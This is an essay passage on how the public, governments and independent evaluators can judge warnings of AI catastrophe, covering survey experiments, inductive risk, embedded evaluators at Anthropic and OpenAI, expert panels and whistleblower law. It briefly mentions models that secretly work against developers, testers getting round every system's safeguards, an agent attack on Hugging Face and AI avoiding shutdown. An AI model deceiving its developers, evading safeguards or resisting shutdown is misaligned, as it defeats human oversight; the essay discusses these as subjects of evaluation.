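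In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether such talk distracts the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

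The headlines about extinction made people more worried about it, raising their rating of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The rating of AI's capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third could easily have been chance. This rating should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from present harms. In every group, participants thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

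One result did suggest that reading about extinction distracts people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests (P = 0.051). The third and largest experiment found no such drop. Ratings were 0.11 points higher, which was not statistically significant. The earlier drop was most likely due to chance.

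This is good evidence against the claim that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But Lennard's argument is mainly about powerful people, and the experiments did not test that. Voters can worry about both kinds of risk more easily than a legislature can address both, because hearing time is limited. Reading five headlines is also much less exposure than weeks of news coverage. Hoes was careful to tell the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. To test Lennard's claim, someone would have to compare how legislators and newspapers divided their attention between these risks before and after September 2026.

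Extinction may not even hold people's attention especially well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about it have not led to sustained public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Their paper appeared ten months before Coxon's post reached 150 million views, so the claim about public action may need revising. If attention is scarce, talk of present harms can also distract from extinction, so neither camp can show that its own concern deserves more attention by pointing out that the other takes some of it.

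### How much evidence is enough

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgements when deciding whether to accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand much more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the possibility of such a mistake "inductive risk", which is also the title of a reference article on the debate.

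In the table's example, a government needs enough evidence to put p above the break-even probability of 0.014% before it takes the cheap measure, and above 1.4% before it takes the expensive one. So two people who agree completely about the evidence on AI may still disagree about whether it is enough to act on, because they have different actions in mind or fear different mistakes.

Richard Jeffrey objected that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let others decide what to do. Isaac Levi objected that Rudner had confused deciding what to believe with deciding how to act, and that only decisions about action need this kind of value judgement. Henschen, in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, thinks that neither objection has received an adequate answer.

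Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that values enter much earlier, when scientists choose methods and describe their data. Her examples come from studies of dioxin, a toxic chemical. Before anyone calculates a probability, a pathologist who examines tissue from exposed rats has to decide whether to count a borderline growth as a tumour. Counting it makes dioxin look more dangerous and may lead to unnecessary regulation, but leaving it out may lead to cancers that regulation could have prevented.

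AI researchers face a similar choice when they decide whether an ambiguous record of a model's behaviour shows deception. Those who mainly fear missing a dangerous system will report deception more often than those who fear wrongly accusing a harmless one, and their totals will influence everyone's estimate of p. Researchers can reduce this problem by publishing the borderline cases and reporting totals with and without them.

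Jeffrey's advice is still right for the final number. Suppose a safety researcher thinks the risk is 1% but says 3%, because underestimating it would be much worse than overestimating it. A listener who puts 3% into the rule will multiply it by L, which already accounts for how bad the disaster would be. She will count the stakes twice, and the expensive measure will seem worth $120 trillion when at the researcher's real estimate it is worth $40 trillion. A sceptic who lowers his estimate because he dislikes regulation makes the opposite mistake.

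### Which parts belong to specialists and which to the public

Estimating p and r is a job for specialists. The specialists needed for p differ for each claim that makes up the warning. For r, people who know how governments and markets behave will often know more than people who train models. Economists can estimate much of C.

Specialists have no special authority over L, because it depends on questions about what matters: whether to count people who haven't been born, how to weigh a small chance of extinction against cures for people who are ill now, and who should pay for a precaution. Knowing how neural networks work does not help anyone answer these questions, and the public and its representatives should decide them. This also addresses part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about democracy, because voters can reasonably accept someone else's uncertain forecast if they have chosen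 for themselves how cautious to be.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence about AI that people send to American regulators, distinguishes two roles for specialists. An "issue advocate" narrows the choice of policies by presenting evidence for a particular one, while an "honest broker" widens it by presenting diverse views. Bengio and colleagues chose to be brokers. More than 100 experts helped with their report, which recommends no policy. Coxon chose to be an advocate when he called for a pause. That is legitimate, but a listener can trust his account of what researchers believe without trusting his policy as much.

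Bostrom's paper shows that someone can warn about AI without favouring a long delay. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to raise concern about AI, and he still takes the danger very seriously. But he now argues that people alive today would probably live longer if superintelligence were built fairly soon. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without it, and that it could keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds, who would live about 1,400 years at their current death rate. Building it would then lengthen the average life as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would drop to 33%. When Bostrom assumes that safety research lowers the risk over time, he usually finds that a delay of up to a few years is best, and he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

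Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much extinction risk a planner acting for all of humanity should accept in return for the enormous economic growth that AI might bring. They find that the planner would pay a great deal to lower the risk and, if nobody could eliminate it, might prefer to forgo the technology. They assume a realistic aversion to risk, and could overturn this conclusion only by letting the benefit people get from growing richer rise without limit. Bostrom, who adds up expected years of life, comes close to the opposite conclusion. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, a mathematician who fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, calls the position Bostrom defends "abhorrent".

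No discovery about AI would settle that argument. A listener can accept Hubinger's 10% figure and agree with Bostrom that companies should continue, or with Coxon that they should stop. She can also think 10% is far too high and still want governments to take the cheap measure. Disliking a pause is a reason to look for other precautions, but not to think the danger is smaller.

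## Institutions that can check a warning

When a government wants better evidence before paying for an expensive precaution, much of that evidence is inside AI companies, where officials and voters cannot see it. Institutions can do part of the checking for them. Someone who hears a warning may doubt the speaker's competence, suspect the speaker's motives, wonder whether the people who agree reached their views independently, or disagree with the speaker about what matters. An institution that helps with one of these problems may not help with the others.

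### Evaluators inside the companies

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, tests what AI models can do and how they behave. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised evaluators like METR the same access as an employee, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. The company said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious people. Outsiders therefore see the evidence and publish their conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings.

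Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

METR's first large product was an estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1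 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speed-up just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

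These disagreements are modest, but nobody outside could have found them. An evaluator helps most with the problem of motive. Suppose a company would call its risk low 95% of the time if the risk was low and 76% of the time if it was high. The company's reassurance then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.25. If an evaluator with full access would agree 90% of the time when the risk was low and 30% of the time when it was high, the evaluator's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 3.

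### What the public gets to see

METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

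A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026) replied on 4 December in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She refused to give the committee the unredacted report, but broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

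With this much redacted, readers have to take the evaluator's word for its conclusions. METR acknowledges that much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations, so an honest evaluator could have chosen the wrong one, and no other specialist can notice the mistake. Anthropic could reduce the problem without publishing anything by letting a second, unconnected evaluator read the same material and announce whether it agrees. Heavy redaction is also avoidable. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models early in 2026, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marks.

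On 16 November, OpenAI made its own arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research looks for models that secretly work against their developers. Transluce is reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. The table compares the terms for Apollo Research and Transluce, taken from their announcements and from OpenAI, with METR's terms at Anthropic.

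| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests |
| Publication | No company veto | Two reports, but nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Editorial control, but no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
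| Redaction | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Non-public information, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full text |

All three may tell the public when redactions affect their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work is an essential part of the agreement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also promises to list what Transluce's staff asked to see and what OpenAI refused.

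Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, and many safety researchers think the company has not delivered it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read staff's internal messages about their work. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), is glad the company did this voluntarily but agrees that it falls short of Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire, whose main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, is close to doing contract work.

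The rule about what staff say seems the most damaging of these limits. If an engineer tells Apollo Research about a failure that left no written record, and OpenAI declines to confirm it, the public will learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. The delay is sensible for a security hole that criminals could use, but harder to justify for a finding that would only embarrass the company.

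### How independent are the evaluators?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. It takes no payment but accepts free use of the companies' models, which would otherwise cost a great deal. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges adds that an auditor with such ties would probably have to withdraw, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

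Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. It can criticise Anthropic but cannot make it do anything, so Amodei's comparison with banking overstates its power. The argument about friendship is weaker, because METR's friends at Anthropic probably include people who share Evan Hubinger's fears, and such ties could make an evaluator too alarmed as easily as too lenient. METR has also corrected the company in public. After an earlier review, METR (2026) published both its original and its revised opinion, explained the differences, and said it expected Anthropic to amend its own document. Gyges suggests that an accounting firm should review METR for conflicts of interest, which would cost little and would help a listener more than anyone's assurances.

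METR's opinion that AI is dangerous adds little to Hubinger's for someone counting how many experts agree, because METR's staff and Hubinger have heard many of the same arguments. METR's measurements add more, because its staff made them from data and could have got a different result.

Even a perfectly independent evaluator can only check claims that somebody knows how to test. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science of auditing hasn't kept up with the talk about it. Companies don't make standard claims about safety that an outsider could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a more powerful system would try to escape human control. An evaluator can tell the public how fast Anthropic's models are improving, which bears on the first of the warning's four claims, but it has no way to measure the chance of extinction.

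The UK AI Security Institute, founded by the British government in 2023, avoids some of these difficulties. It is funded by taxpayers and can draw on the government's knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, so its motives and competence are both easier to trust than a small nonprofit's. Companies voluntarily give it access to their models, often before release. In a review published in December 2025, its staff reported that they had found a way round the safeguards of every system they had tested. But this took ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

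The institute decides what to publish, but it has no legal power to demand access to models, so it depends on the companies' goodwill. It also has to protect their secrets as well as the state's. When it first published test results, in 2024, it identified the five models only by colours, so readers could learn what AI models in general could do but not which company's model had a problem. The institute is also part of a government that has signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in the hope of investment and better public services, and ministers who want that investment have a reason to prefer mild findings.

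### Panels that summarise the evidence

An expert panel summarises published research for busy officials. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, began with an agreement at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers, but the writers decide what the report includes.

The writers report disagreement in words. The January 2025 edition says that some experts think a loss of control over AI is implausible in the next several years, some think it likely, and others see a modest chance that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. The February 2026 edition takes a similar approach. This is fair to all sides, and a listener who has heard only Hubinger or only Gary Marcus will learn that serious people hold other views, though not how many hold each one or who has the better reasons.

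The United Nations General Assembly created a second body in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They are to produce a yearly summary of research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, without prescribing policy. The broad membership helps with independence, because a researcher in Nairobi is less likely than one in San Francisco to have formed her views among Anthropic's staff. The panel could also state how many members hold each view and which evidence they disagree about, which would be more precise than citing "some experts". But the United States, home to most of the leading companies, voted against appointing the members, and the panel cannot compel any company to show it unpublished results.

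The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) states uncertainty more precisely. It rates its confidence in a finding by the quality of the evidence and the agreement among specialists, and it assigns probabilities to ordinary words, so that "likely" means at least 66%. Governments approve the main summary line by line, which makes the findings difficult for them to disown later. But the process is slow, and the search for agreement can exclude what matters most. In 2007 the IPCC's projected range for sea level rise left out the possibility that ice sheets would begin to flow much faster, because scientists did not understand the process well enough to quantify it. A panel on AI that published only what everyone could quantify would leave out the risk of extinction.

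Keeping up is harder for institutions that assess AI than for those that assess climate. The 2026 edition of Bengio's report came out months before the summer's break-ins. His team had already begun publishing shorter updates between editions because a yearly report went out of date too quickly.

### Bringing opponents together

In an adversarial collaboration, the people who disagree work together to find out why, instead of having a panel describe their disagreement from outside. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2023 with 22 people, after its persuasion tournament had changed few minds. Half were worried about AI, most of them AI specialists, and half were sceptical, most of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read each other's arguments, talked, and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their estimates.

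The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. This narrowed the gap from 250-fold to about 170-fold, after far more careful discussion than most people give the subject.

The best short-term crux was whether an evaluator such as METR would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would be expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap between the two groups' forecasts. The groups also agreed on more than is apparent from their headline figures. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans by 2100, and over the next thousand years the sceptics put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI at 30% and the worried group at 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore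 about how quickly the danger would arrive. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, with time to adapt, and no single discovery before 2030 was likely to overturn that expectation.

An exercise like this helps a listener judge competence, because each side's most capable critics look for its mistakes. It also makes simple misunderstanding a much less plausible explanation for the disagreement. A listener still can't learn from it which side is right, and 22 people are too few to represent everyone who holds either view.

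In 1967, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a process closer to a trial. In his "science court", advocates for each side would question each other in front of judges who were scientists from other fields. The judges would rule only on facts and leave policy to elected officials. An American advisory group developed the idea in the 1970s, but no government adopted it, and an attempt to use it in a dispute over a power line in Minnesota failed. Many critics doubted that anyone could neatly separate facts from values. Heather Douglas made the same point about borderline tumours.

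A science court would be little help in deciding whether AI will kill everyone, since the judges would hear mostly forecasts. It could do better with the Hugging Face attack, where the questions are what the model did, what OpenAI had told it to do, and who could have stopped it. METR has already investigated the agents' behaviour there. A court would add cross-examination, which would expose a weak account from either side.

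### Protecting employees who speak out

Outside evaluators see what a company agrees to show them. Employees may know what it didn't show, but they can lose their jobs, shares and friends by disclosing it. The 2024 open letter asked for protection from retaliation, and California law has provided some since January 2026. The law forbids the largest AI developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities or a responsible person inside the company. The developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such reports.

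The law would have given Jacob Coxon little protection. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and he worked on pretraining. It also protects reports to officials and managers rather than posts on X. A general fear that superintelligence will kill everyone may also be too vague to count as a specific danger.

Firing employees can discourage their colleagues, whatever the reason. NPR reports that OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He later called Altman's pledge of access "an awkward overpromise".

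Legal protection addresses one problem of motive, the pressure to stay silent. It does not make a speaker competent, and it makes speaking out weaker evidence of sincerity. Coxon's lost shares were evidence of his sincerity because he had to give them up. The silence of others who share a concern also hardly changes the weight of a warning from someone who does speak. Protection is therefore useful mainly because it lets someone with a test result or an internal memo give it to a person who can check it, rather than because it leads more employees to voice their fears on television.

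### Citizens' assemblies

None of these institutions can tell the public how much economic growth to give up for a lower risk of extinction. A citizens' assembly can at least show what ordinary people choose after they have had time to think. Organisers pick the members by lottery so that the group resembles the population. Specialists brief the members, who discuss the question for several days before making recommendations. In 2024 Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen people for three weekends to discuss AI and the European Union's policy on it.

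Assemblies address the problem of values better than the polls that followed Coxon's post, in which people answered at once and didn't have to accept any trade-offs. But members depend on the specialists who brief them. If the organisers invite only Hubinger's colleagues, or only writers from Emily Bender's reading list, the members will deliberate carefully but hear only one side's facts. An assembly should consider which precautions the country should take if the risk is 0.4% and which if it is 3%. It should not vote on which figure is right, because its members are chosen by lottery, not for their skill at forecasting. Governments can ignore an assembly's recommendations, and have often done so on other subjects.

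### How reporters choose and question experts

Most people will never read METR's reports and will learn of the warnings through journalists. *How to think about journalism in a world of experts* (Time, 2025), by a Norwegian science reporter, criticises how his profession handles experts. Reporters often can't assess what a specialist tells them, but they quote the specialist anyway. The quotation serves as evidence because it shows where the claim came from, which spares the reporter what the media scholar Matt Carlson calls the "extra labour of adjudicating". A 2013 comparison of nine countries found that experts made up 26% of the sources in online news, 19% in print and 10% on television.

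Experts and news outlets gain authority from each other when experts appear in the news. Quoting an opponent for balance doesn't tell readers which of the two is right. According to Time, reporters who knowingly give a platform to someone who is mistaken or uninformed produce "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without regard to whether they are true.

He chooses experts by turning to Anderson's criteria and to people with meta-expertise. He concludes from research on political forecasting that reporters should hold experts to account for their past performance. He learned during the Covid-19 pandemic to match the expert to the question. Epidemiologists knew how to slow the virus, but reporters also needed economists, lawyers and specialists in child welfare. Medical training could not settle how much freedom people should give up for fewer deaths.

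An institution checking a warning about AI should ask a safety researcher about control, and other people about epidemics, armies and governments. It should also disclose who holds shares in what, for sceptics as well as for those who warn. It can ask three simple questions about an estimate. What period does the number cover? Which part of it comes from your own work, and which from colleagues? What would you have to see to halve it? A sceptic who calls the danger negligible should get the same questions, with "double" in place of "halve". The television interviewer whom Geoffrey Hinton shocked did not need to know any computer science to ask him why 10% was a better estimate than 1%.
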